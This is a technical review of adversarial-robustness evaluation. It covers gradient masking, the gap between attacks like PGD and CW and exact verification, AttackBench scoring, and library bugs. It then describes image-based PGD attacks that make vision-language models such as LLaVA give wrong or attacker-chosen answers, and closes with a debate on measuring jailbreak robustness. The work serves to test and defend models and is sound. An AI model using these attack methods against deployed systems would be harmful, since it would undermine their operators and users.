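These are the accuracies of a six-layer network on CIFAR-10, in percent:

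| Test | Ordinary training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90.74 | 88.50 |
| PGD, L2 budget of 7.0 | 5.00 | 55.77 |
| PGD, L∞ budget of 8/255 | 13.35 | 15.76 |
| PGD, L∞ budget of 16/255 | 0.29 | 4.18 |
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 15.42 | 16.71 |
| Square Attack, as reported | 11.60 | 11.96 |
| Transfer from the ordinary network, L2 budget of 7.0 | – | 8.29 |

The headline result, a rise in accuracy from 5 to 56 percent under L2 PGD, conflicts with the result of the 16/255 test. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 16/255 gives an L2 distance of about 3.5, so every adversarial example from that test also fits within the L2 budget of 7.0. The true accuracy at that budget is therefore at most 4.18 percent, the accuracy in the 16/255 test, and L2 PGD missed errors on more than half of the test images.

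The transfer result also supports this conclusion. Adversarial examples built on the ordinary network reduced the other network's accuracy to 8.29 percent, while a direct attack with full access reduced it only to 55.77 percent. A black-box attack that outperforms a white-box one is among the warning signs that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner listed in 2018.

L2 PGD fails both when a network is robust and when its gradients are masked, so its failure doesn't show which is the case. Transfer attacks and Square Attack don't follow the target's gradients, so they can expose masking if they succeed, but their failure doesn't prove robustness. The scores in the AutoAttack table never rise from one attack to the next, which suggests that each is the accuracy left after all the attacks so far. If so, 11.96 percent is the combined result of all four attacks, and Square Attack alone may have left a higher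 accuracy. Either way, the network is hardly more robust than the ordinary one.

Zou and colleagues compared successive gradients on the two networks to explain why L2 PGD fails. The gradients point in similar directions on the ordinary network, but are smaller and often point in partly opposite directions on the other. Their L2 attack divides each gradient by its length, so the smaller size shouldn't matter, but the reversals may mean that the steps are too large. Each step was 0.3 long, close to the average total distance the CW attack needed to reach a random target on an undefended CIFAR-10 network. The same PGD settings left an undefended ResNet-18, a deeper standard network, with 46.08 percent accuracy. Zou and colleagues attribute this to the architecture, but it could equally be another failure of the attack.

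The paper acknowledges that reinforcement learning alone makes adversarial examples harder to find without removing them. Its larger claim is about a network that combines reinforcement learning with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, that network's final accuracy under AutoAttack was 32.41 percent, compared with 19.55 percent for adversarial training alone. It also kept 30.88 percent accuracy on adversarial examples transferred from the ordinary network, so some of its robustness is probably real.

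The size of the gain is less certain. The adversarial training used one-step FGSM examples with a budget of 3/255, which is a weak baseline. If the AutoAttack figures are cumulative, Square Attack lowered the combined network's accuracy by 3 points after the gradient-based attacks, more than the 0.2 points that trigger AutoAttack's warning about masked gradients. On CIFAR-100 and a 100-class version of ImageNet, the final advantage was only about one point. Zou and colleagues did not design an attack specifically for their training method and acknowledge that such an attack might find further weaknesses.

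## How close the attacks come to the true worst case

PGD and CW search for the most damaging change to an image but are not guaranteed to find it. On small networks, slower programs can compute the exact worst case, which shows how much the attacks miss. Nobody can do this for large networks, so researchers compare each attack with the best result from any known attack.

### CW against the proven minimum

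Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, measured how far CW's distances lie above the true minimum. They used Reluplex, a program that either finds an adversarial example within a given distance or proves that none exists. For each image and target label, they worked as follows:

1. Run CW to get an adversarial example at some distance d. The true minimum lies between 0 and d.
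2. Run Reluplex with a distance inside that range.
3. If it finds an example, lower the top of the range. If it proves there is none, raise the bottom.
4. Repeat until the range is narrower than 0.001.

Finding the true worst case takes a lot of computation. The networks consist mostly of ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once every unit is fixed as on or off, the network is linear and the problem is easy, but n unfixed units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations. The test network therefore had fewer than 100 hidden units, though it classified 97 percent of MNIST digits correctly.

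Carlini and colleagues attacked ten images, targeting each of the nine wrong labels, which gave 90 cases per norm. They did this for an ordinary network and for one trained against PGD. The table covers only the cases that Reluplex finished. Its last column averages the improvements from the individual cases, so it differs from the gap between the two means.

| Training | Norm | Cases finished | Mean CW distance | Mean true minimum | Average improvement |
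|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | L∞ | 38 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarial | L∞ | 81 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary | L1 | 6 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarial | L1 | 64 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Leaving out the row with six finished cases, Carlini and colleagues conclude that CW came within about 12 percent of the minimum in L∞ and 6 percent in L1. But the finished cases are a biased sample. On the ordinary network, CW's mean L∞ distance was 0.042 in the finished cases and 0.063 over all 90, so the mean for the unfinished cases was about 0.078. CW's error on those more distant examples is unknown.

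In many cases the error was larger than the average, with the true minimum 30 or 40 percent closer than CW's result, because gradient descent had settled in a local minimum. When Carlini and colleagues first moved the image a small step towards the true minimum, gradient descent then found it. Random first steps did not help much, so extra restarts would probably not have closed the gap. The errors also clustered by image. For a digit 9 on the adversarially trained network, the true minima were 21 to 47 percent better than CW's results. Attacking every wrong label therefore gives less protection against a bad search than nine independent attempts would.

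The exact distances also give evidence about adversarial training that no later attack can overturn. In the 35 L∞ cases that Reluplex finished on both networks, adversarial training raised the mean true minimum distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. CW's error was about the same on both networks, so training against PGD had not made CW less accurate. In 7 of the 35 cases, though, the adversarially trained network had the closer adversarial example, by 12.8 percent on average.

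### PGD against exact verification

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, made exact verification two to three orders of magnitude faster and compared it with PGD. A mixed-integer program is a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a ReLU has input x and output y, and x lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. The program describes the unit with four constraints:

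y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ x − l·(1 − a), where a is 0 or 1.

If a = 1, the second and fourth constraints force y to equal x. If a = 0, the first and third force y to be zero.

Each undecided *a* can double the work, so the method first calculates how far each unit's input can move when the image changes by at most ε. A unit whose input can't change sign needs no *a*. In one convolutional network with 4,804 ReLUs, about 121 per image remained undecided at ε = 0.1, and each image took 3.5 seconds on average.

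The table shows five MNIST networks for which the program settled every test image. The figures are percentages of images classified correctly.

| Network | L∞ budget | Clean | Under PGD | Exact | PGD too high by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.1 | 98.11 | 95.89 | 95.62 | 0.27 |
| Convolutional | 0.2 | 95.77 | 90.46 | 89.32 | 1.14 |
| Convolutional | 0.3 | 88.60 | 77.30 | 74.21 | 3.09 |
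| Convolutional | 0.4 | 73.87 | 60.78 | 51.02 | 9.76 |
| Fully connected | 0.1 | 95.98 | 90.97 | 90.26 | 0.71 |

PGD's accuracy estimate was nearly exact on the first network and almost ten percentage points too high on the fourth. Each convolutional row is a separate network trained for its own budget, so the budget may not be the only cause of this difference. Another network, trained by a different method, had a true accuracy of at most 85.64 percent at ε = 0.1, compared with 88.49 percent under PGD.

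Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD was far more likely to miss an adversarial example if the image's true minimum distance was close to ε. The CW results suggest that this happens because attacks overestimate the minimum distance. If an attack's distances are typically 10 percent too long, it needs about 0.105 for an image with a true minimum of 0.095, so the image will seem safe at ε = 0.1. The same attack will still succeed on an image with a minimum of 0.05. The error in robust accuracy therefore depends on how many images have their nearest adversarial example at a distance just below ε.

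The largest network tested, a CIFAR-10 classifier with 107,496 units, had 23.48 percent accuracy under PGD at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Its true worst-case accuracy at that budget is between 22.40 and 22.71 percent. Even without an attack, its accuracy was only 27.07 percent.

This network and the convolutional ones in the table are fast to verify in large part because they were trained to make robustness easy to prove. When the same convolutional design was trained against PGD instead, about 546 units per image were undecided and verification took 136 seconds. Verification timed out on some images, so the true accuracy is known only to be between 92.79 and 95.79 percent. PGD gave 95.90 percent, so even on this small MNIST network its error could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 3.1 points. For the adversarially trained models at the top of RobustBench, exact verification can't yet determine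 how far off the attacks are.

### AttackBench and its optimality score

In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) replaced the exact minimum distance for each image with the best known distance, which is the smallest successful change found by any attack. They tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks on five CIFAR-10 models, and a smaller selection on four ImageNet models. The code came from six public libraries and the attacks' inventors.

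Every attack could make at most 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting both forward and backward passes. A PGD step needs one of each, so PGD could take at most 1,000 steps. Because the benchmark compares distances, PGD and other fixed-budget attacks had to divide their steps among ten values of ε, which left about 100 steps for each. The search doubles ε after a failure or halves it after a success, then narrows the range between a value that failed and one that succeeded. Most CW code defaults to 10,000 steps and several runs to find the constant c, but here the whole search had to fit within the 2,000 passes.

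The optimality score compares two curves of robust accuracy against budget: the attack's own and the one implied by the best known distances. Let ρ be the clean accuracy and ε₀ the smallest budget at which the best known curve reaches zero. If A is the area under the attack's curve up to ε₀, and A* is the area under the best known curve, then

optimality = (ρ·ε₀ − A) / (ρ·ε₀ − A*)

An attack that matches the best known distance on every image scores 1, and one that never succeeds scores 0. Global optimality is this score averaged over all the models.

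Suppose a model classifies four images correctly, and their best known distances are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Then ρ = 1 and ε₀ = 0.4. Because ρ = 1, the area under a curve is the average distance, with distances above ε₀ counted as ε₀. The best known area is 0.25. An attack that finds distances of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 has an area of 0.3, so its score is (0.4 − 0.3)/(0.4 − 0.25), or 67 percent.

The score depends heavily on the hardest image. If the fourth image were at 4.0 on both curves, the attack would score 98 percent, even though its distances for the second and third images would still be just as far off.

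The best known distance can also be far from the true minimum. The best version of Auto-PGD scored 95.8 percent in both L2 and L∞ on k-Winners-Take-All, a CIFAR-10 model with masked gradients. But AttackBench includes only gradient-based attacks, and the gradient-free Square Attack had already fooled this model on many images where Auto-PGD failed. A high score on this model may therefore mean only that all the attacks in AttackBench fail in similar ways.

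### Where PGD, CW and newer attacks rank

The table gives each attack's global optimality on CIFAR-10, in percent, using the best implementation unless otherwise stated. The L2 entries for the basic iterative method, PGD, PDPGD and CW are averages of the scores Cinà and colleagues list for the five models.

| Attack | Type | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD | Fixed-budget | 92.9 | 97.5 |
| Auto-PGD, targeted | Fixed-budget | 92.2 | 97.6 |
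| Basic iterative method | Fixed-budget | 88.3 | 94.6 |
| PGD | Fixed-budget | 83.0 | 93.2 |
| DDN (2019) | Minimum-norm | 92.9 | – |
| PDPGD (2021) | Minimum-norm | 75.9 | 90.8 |
| CW | Minimum-norm | 81.8 | 62.5 (weaker of two versions) |

DDN, which adjusts the allowed distance as it runs, ties with Auto-PGD for first place in L2. Auto-PGD did so even though it was designed for a fixed ε and had to divide its steps among ten values of ε. Ordinary PGD was about four points behind the leaders in L∞ and ten points behind in L2.

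CW's L2 average is low mainly because of two unusual models, k-Winners-Take-All and a model trained for provable robustness. Three of the five CW implementations scored 61 to 79 percent on the former and 44 to 58 percent on the latter, but 94 to 96 percent on the undefended network and the most strongly defended one, a recent adversarially trained model. The limit on passes may also have hurt CW, which has to repeat its search for different values of c. ALMA, a 2021 attack that adjusts the trade-off controlled by c during a single run, scored over 98 percent on the undefended and strongly defended networks but 37.6 percent on k-Winners-Take-All.

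In the L0 norm, a 2024 attack called σ-zero scored 98.4 percent, compared with 66.7 percent for a version of PGD adapted to that norm. On ImageNet, DDN scored highest in L2 with 98.6 percent, and targeted Auto-PGD scored highest in L∞ with 99.2 percent. The basic iterative method, a decade-old attack, scored nearly as high, with 97.3 percent in L2 and 98 percent in L∞.

Nearly all the leading attacks ignore the length of the gradient when choosing how far to move, and none of the first-place attacks uses a fixed step size. This agrees with earlier findings about PGD. But the attacks also differ in many other ways, so the ranking can't show how much each feature contributes.

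No attack reached 100 percent, so each one missed closer adversarial examples that another attack found. This supports running several different attacks, as AutoAttack does.

### The same attack in different libraries

An attack's implementation sometimes mattered more than which attack was used. Cinà and colleagues' most striking example is Auto-PGD in the L1 norm on CIFAR-10, which scored 90.9 percent with its inventors' code and 26 percent with the ART library. They traced the difference to the default number of random starts, which is five in ART and one in the original. The extra starts used up the allowed passes before the search could reach small values of ε, although restarts usually make an attack stronger.

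Some of the 65-point gap in L1 may also come from a difference in algorithms. The benchmark's tables list the higher score under a version of Auto-PGD made for L1, and the lower one under ordinary Auto-PGD. In L2 and L∞, where both scores came from ordinary Auto-PGD, ART was only about 20 points behind.

Auto-PGD's scores varied just as much between implementations on ImageNet. The AdvLib library's version scored 97 percent in L∞, and the original code scored 39.1 percent. Cinà and colleagues noticed that AdvLib uses the difference-of-logits-ratio loss by default, while the original code uses cross-entropy. But the original code scored 97.5 percent on CIFAR-10, so cross-entropy doesn't always lower the score this much.

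Results for ordinary PGD also varied between libraries. On the strongly defended CIFAR-10 model, the L2 version in TorchAttacks scored 94.9 percent and AdvLib's scored 29.4 percent. AdvLib had some of the best versions of other attacks, so a library's general reputation does not reliably indicate how good its version of any one attack is.

Some CW code computes the gradients of two logits separately and then subtracts them, which takes two backward passes. Subtracting the logits first would take only one.

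Cinà and colleagues also report five programming errors, including these four crashes:

- The original code for the Brendel and Bethge attack stops if any of its starting images is not misclassified.
- DeepFool in TorchAttacks fails on a batch if a label equals the number of classes.
- FAB in TorchAttacks crashes in the L1 norm.
- FMN, a newer minimum-norm attack, crashes in Foolbox's L0 version.

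A weak default setting is harder to notice than a crash because it produces an ordinary-looking accuracy figure that is too high. The European Union's AI Act sets robustness and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems. In a follow-up, *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) note that a system could seem to meet these requirements because the attack used to test it was faulty. They advise testers to check an attack's implementation before relying on it.

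Defenders make coding errors too. Carlini broke the Sabre defence in 2024 by changing one line of code. The mistake was a misplaced use of BPDA, which a better attack from a well-tested library would not have fixed.

### Checks that show when an attack is failing

One of the five warning signs published in 2018 was an attack that fails on some images even with no limit on the size of the change. The 2019 guide *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* also recommends checking for this, which can be done without knowing the true worst case.

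AttackBench detected serious failures in two attack implementations on the undefended CIFAR-10 network. In the L2 norm, TorchAttacks' Auto-PGD made one forward pass and no backward passes, and its success rate of 5.2 percent was the network's error rate without an attack. DeepRobust's PGD fooled the same network on only 21.1 percent of images.

The benchmark nevertheless lists an optimality of 66.2 percent for that run of Auto-PGD. An attack that changes no labels should score zero by definition, so the scores of implementations that fail this check are unreliable.

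The check can't detect an attack that works but is inefficient. ART's version of Auto-PGD succeeded on 98.8 percent of images in the L1 norm, but its optimality was 26 percent because the adversarial examples it found were usually much further from the original images than necessary.

Zimmermann and colleagues test whether an attack can find a planted adversarial example. Their test is more demanding than the unlimited-budget check because it uses the same budget as the evaluation. An attack that succeeds only with very large changes would pass the unlimited-budget check but could fail this test.

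Other failures appear only in the sequence of images an attack produces. Pintor and colleagues, in *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2022), found that some implementations return the last image of a run even if an earlier one was better. If a run crosses the decision boundary at step 400 and drifts back by step 1,000, the code reports a failure even though it had found an adversarial example. Cinà and colleagues avoided this by recording the best image seen at any step. Their scores therefore reflect the best image from each run, and someone who uses the same library directly may get worse results.

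A smooth attack run is not a reliable sign of robustness, although the similar loss curves Durgule found are weak evidence of this. The curves came from runs at ε = 0.1 on two networks, one trained with a budget of 0.1 and the other with 0.2. At ε = 0.1 the two networks were almost equally robust, with accuracies of 72.98 and 75.26 percent, so similar curves are to be expected. Their accuracies differed widely only at ε = 0.2, where they were 8.35 and 68.24 percent.

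Durgule measured how closely successive gradients aligned, on a scale where 1 means identical directions. At the first step, the average was 0.758 for the network trained with the smaller budget and 0.198 for the one trained with the larger budget. The two networks were about equally robust at the budget used for these runs, so steadier gradients did not go with greater robustness.

Durgule found that the number of steps before the label changed separated the networks best. This count is closely related to robust accuracy, since the images whose labels don't change in all 20 steps are the ones a single PGD run fails to break. If PGD is too weak, both measures will overstate robustness.

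## Using the attacks on models that read images and text

PGD needs an input that can change by small amounts and a loss with a usable gradient, but the output doesn't have to be one label from a fixed list. Models that answer questions about photographs meet both conditions, so researchers can attack them through the image much as they attack a classifier. Text inputs are harder to attack this way because words can't change by small amounts.

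### A loss for written answers

A vision-language model combines an image encoder, which turns a picture into vectors, with a language model, which writes text based on those vectors and the user's question. LLaVA, an open model used in much of this research, uses the image encoder from CLIP, a pair of networks trained to give matching images and captions similar vectors.

The language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, write the loss for a reference answer y as

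L(x, q, y) = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x, q)

where x is the image and q is the question. This is the cross-entropy of each token, added up over the answer. PGD raises it with its usual signed steps and projections, changing only the image. A targeted attack replaces y with text of the attacker's choice and lowers the loss instead.

Suppose the reference answer is "two dogs", and the model gives "two" a probability of 0.9 and "dogs" after it a probability of 0.8. The loss is 0.33. If an attack cuts the first probability to 0.2, the loss rises to 1.83, but the model may now answer "2 dogs", which is just as correct. A higher loss therefore doesn't always mean a worse answer. This mismatch between the loss and the attack's goal also weakened attacks on some of the 2020 defences.

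*On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2023) showed early on that image attacks work on OpenFlamingo, another open model, in both captioning and question answering.

### Two open models under PGD

Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, attacked LLaVA-1.5-13B and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision. LLaVA passes the image vectors to its language model through a simple projection layer, while Llama uses a more complex set of attention layers and had far more training data. The test used 500 questions from VQA v2, a dataset of open-ended questions about photographs, each with several human answers. PGD ran for 5 steps at the smallest L∞ budget and 30 at the largest. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly:

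| L∞ budget | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Llama 3.2 Vision |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.4 | 42.8 |
| 2/255 | 80.4 | 36.2 |
| 8/255 | 79.0 | 33.0 |
| 16/255 | 76.8 | 36.2 |
| 128/255 | 67.4 | 37.4 |
| 255/255 | 51.4 | 31.4 |

Fox and colleagues conclude that Llama was more robust than LLaVA in this setup, since its accuracy never fell by more than 10.4 points. But Llama started with lower clean accuracy, and at 8/255 it lost 23 percent of it, compared with about 10 percent for LLaVA. Llama's clean accuracy was also far below the 75.2 percent that Meta reports, which Fox and colleagues attribute mainly to their own implementation, such as how they formatted the prompts.

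The results also suggest that the attack was weak, because they show two of the warning signs of 2018. At 255/255 an attacker can replace the photograph with any other image, yet LLaVA still answered half of the questions correctly. A model can guess some answers without the image, such as the colour of a banana, but an attacker with full control of the image should be able to make many of those guesses wrong too. The second sign is that Llama's accuracy rose from 33.0 to 37.4 percent as the budget grew from 8/255 to 128/255.

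The settings may explain part of this. With a limit of 2/255, five steps of about 0.5/255 can move a pixel value by only about 2.5/255, barely enough to reach the limit from the original image. Fox and colleagues also ran the models in 16-bit arithmetic. They describe the loss only as the model's internal loss and don't say which answer they computed it on. They acknowledge that the computation required limited how far they could tune PGD.

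Scoring free text was also a problem because an answer counted as correct if it contained a human answer or was contained in one. For example, "no" would match "snow". This rule can raise measured accuracy with or without an attack.

### A stronger attack

A much stronger test already existed. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, attacked each question in stages:

1. Run Auto-PGD for 100 steps in 16-bit arithmetic against each of the five most common human answers in turn.
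2. Drop a question as soon as the model's score on it reaches zero.
3. Attack the remaining questions again in 32-bit arithmetic, which is slower but more precise.
4. Run targeted attacks that push the model to answer "Maybe" or "Word", which are wrong for nearly every question.

Using several reference answers makes it less likely that the model will still give a correct answer in different words, and dropping the easy questions leaves more time for the hard ones. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the attack reduced VQA v2 accuracy from 74.5 percent to 2.9 percent at 2/255 and to zero at 4/255. Fox and colleagues had measured an accuracy of 80.4 percent at 2/255 on the 13B model, which uses the same type of encoder with a larger language model. Earlier work that they cite found that larger language models didn't make such systems more robust, so the difference probably comes mostly from the attack. Differences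 in scoring may also contribute, since Schlarmann and colleagues measured a clean accuracy of 75.5 percent for the 13B model, 12 points lower than Fox and colleagues did.

### Making the image encoder robust

Schlarmann and colleagues built this attack to test a defence called FARE. It retrains only CLIP's image encoder, so that an altered image gets nearly the same vector as the original image got before retraining. For each training image x, the loss is

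max over z within ε of x: ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖₂²

where φ is the encoder being trained and φ₀ is the original CLIP encoder. Ten steps of PGD search for the worst z. The training needs no labels, and it took about 0.2 percent of the computation used to train CLIP. Because the vectors for unaltered images stay close to the originals, the new encoder fits into LLaVA without retraining the language model.

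An older method, TeCoA, trains the encoder to match altered ImageNet pictures to the names of their classes. Its loss has no term that keeps the vectors close to the originals, so the language model receives input it wasn't trained on. On unaltered ImageNet images, TeCoA moved the vectors by an average squared distance of 292.7, compared with 47.6 for FARE. Under attack at 4/255, the original encoder's vectors moved by 903.8 and FARE's by 81.9.

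These are the accuracies of LLaVA-1.5-7B on VQA v2, in percent:

| Image encoder | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.5 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 63.2 | 41.0 | 31.7 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 71.7 | 34.9 | 23.0 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 68.3 | 40.7 | 30.5 |

On this dataset, FARE's advantage over TeCoA is its clean accuracy, since the two versions trained at 4/255 are about equally robust.

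Schlarmann and colleagues also tried to make LLaVA write an exact caption of the attacker's choice. At 2/255, attacks on the original encoder succeeded 59.3 percent of the time with 500 steps and every time with 10,000. A tester who stopped at 500 steps would have overestimated the undefended model's robustness. With a robust encoder trained using FARE at 4/255, none of the 150 attempts at 2/255 succeeded, even with 10,000 steps. Schlarmann and colleagues wrote that such attacks were "no longer possible" with this encoder.

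### Later tests of FARE

That claim doesn't extend to larger budgets. When Malik and colleagues repeated the targeted test at 8/255, most attacks on FARE succeeded. They had retrained FARE for larger images, still with a training budget of 4/255. They also measured accuracy on 500 VQA v2 questions at 8/255, using either one Auto-PGD run against a single reference answer or a staged attack modelled on that of Schlarmann and colleagues:

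| Image encoder in LLaVA-1.5-7B | No attack | One Auto-PGD run | Staged attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 75.5 | 26.3 | 0.0 |
| FARE | 67.1 | 35.7 | 19.1 |
| CLIP-style encoder with large-scale adversarial training | 72.4 | 45.3 | 37.6 |

The single run left the undefended model with 26.3 percent accuracy when the true figure was zero. It also understated FARE's lead over the original encoder, giving 9 points instead of 19.

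The encoder in the last row was adversarially trained on a huge collection of web images and captions, and Malik and colleagues then trained LLaVA around it. FARE was only briefly retrained on ImageNet, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. Adversarial training of LLaVA's other parts added 5.2 points to the 37.6 percent. With the original CLIP encoder, the same training lowered average clean accuracy on four question datasets from 54.5 to 36.5 percent and left accuracy under the staged attack at about zero. Malik and colleagues also ran CW attacks on their best model at 8/255, and the results were consistent with those from Auto-PGD.

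They found that undefended models can be protected with less computation by adding random noise to the image before the encoder processes it. This raised accuracy from near zero to about the level of the robust models, even when the attack averaged its gradients over the noise with EOT. But Malik and colleagues say the gain doesn't hold against a fully adaptive white-box attacker. Many randomised defences for image classifiers had the same weakness.

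*Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) also reports that at 8/255 LLaVA fails almost completely with the original encoder but keeps part of its performance with FARE. The paper's method beat FARE by an average of 1.4 points across question datasets.

Some figures in later papers may come from earlier results. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists accuracies for FARE trained at 2/255 of 70.6 percent without an attack, 44.6 percent under attack at 2/255 and 18.6 percent at 4/255. Each equals the average of two image-classification results in the original FARE paper, one for ImageNet and one for 13 other datasets, so the figures probably come from that paper.

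### Why text is harder to attack with gradients

FARE protects only against changes to the image. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) argues that CLIP's text encoder needs its own robust training to protect against changes to the text.

Language models represent each token as a vector, and the loss has a gradient with respect to that vector, but the gradient is hard to follow. Suppose each word has a single number instead of a vector, with "good" at 1.0 and "fine" at 1.6, and the gradient points upwards. A step of 0.1 leads to 1.1, which isn't a word. Rounding to the nearest word gives "good" again, so the attack never leaves its starting point. A step of 0.4 leads to 1.4, which rounds to "fine", but the gradient describes the loss only near 1.0 and may be wrong that far away.

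Stored pixel values are also discrete, but they are close together. A budget of 8/255 allows up to 17 values per pixel, and the CW attack could use a short search to correct any errors caused by rounding. For text, an attacker can still use gradients to choose candidate character or word swaps, but then has to run the model to check each one. A message of 20 tokens with a vocabulary of 30,000 has about 600,000 possible single swaps and about 170 billion pairs of swaps.

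Researchers also have no agreed way to measure the size of a change to text. Counting changed words, the natural counterpart of the L0 norm, doesn't reliably measure how much the meaning changes. Changing "the film was good" to "the film was bad" replaces one word and reverses the meaning, while "I really enjoyed it" shares no words with the original and means much the same. A tester can usually assume that a change of 8/255 to an image leaves the correct label intact, but someone has to check that an altered sentence still fits its original label. Results from papers with different rules for valid edits aren't comparable.

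A small student-oriented study, *Evasion Attacks* (Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer, 2026), illustrates the difference. Hummel and colleagues used PGD to reduce an undefended MNIST network's accuracy from 98.63 to 0.41 percent at ε = 0.3. They also edited a few spam messages by replacing letters with digits, adding spaces and appending a polite phrase, but none got past a spam filter with 98.75 percent accuracy. They conclude that vulnerability depends strongly on the type of input, but this experiment can't establish that, because PGD searched for damaging changes while the text edits were fixed in advance. They acknowledge that the text test was not an optimised attack, and cite earlier work in which carefully designed edits fooled similar language classifiers.

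### Whether the problem has become too vague to measure

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that robustness problems for language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than those for image classifiers. Much of their argument concerns attempts to make models produce text that developers trained them to avoid.

The threat model is the first thing that is hard to define. An image attack must limit how much the attacker can change the image, because the right answer depends on the image. If a model must never produce a certain kind of output, whatever the input, researchers usually let the attacker write anything. Success is also harder to define when the output is free text and the goal is as broad as avoiding harm.

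Without a precise goal or a bounded set of inputs, attackers and defenders have no clear optimisation problem. Rando and colleagues write that gradient-based searches over text can be close to random search, and that human experts still find stronger attacks than programs do. Certified defences and adversarial training for images both rely on a stated limit on the attacker, and these settings have no such limit.

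Evaluations often use a second language model to judge the answers. The judge can make mistakes, and a defence that filters outputs with a similar model may score almost perfectly because it makes the same mistakes. A model that refuses every request would also look safe, so testers must also measure usefulness. Companies update their closed models without notice, which makes results hard to reproduce.

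Rando and colleagues discuss several objections. One is that researchers have simply moved from toy problems to real ones, which are messier. Another is that preventing an output in every context should be easier than classifying every image correctly. They reply that the same information can take many forms, and that methods for spotting bad behaviour inside a model resemble the adversarial-example detectors that failed in 2017. In response to the point that newer models are harder to attack, they say that average behaviour has improved much more than worst-case behaviour.

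Their claim about human experts dates from early 2025 and may be weaker now, since *Claudini* reported that AI agents can improve attack algorithms. But *Claudini* compared the agents' attacks with other programs' attacks, not people's, and better search methods don't determine what should count as a successful attack.

Rando and colleagues accept that demonstrating a real security flaw is valuable even when nobody can measure it precisely, but for scientific understanding they recommend well-defined sub-problems, such as norm-bounded changes to images. Image attacks on question answering come close to this because they have a fixed budget and human reference answers, and they show measurable progress. Under the staged attack at 8/255, LLaVA's accuracy rises from zero with the original encoder to 37.6 percent with the best encoder in the table, which is still only about half of its clean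 accuracy.
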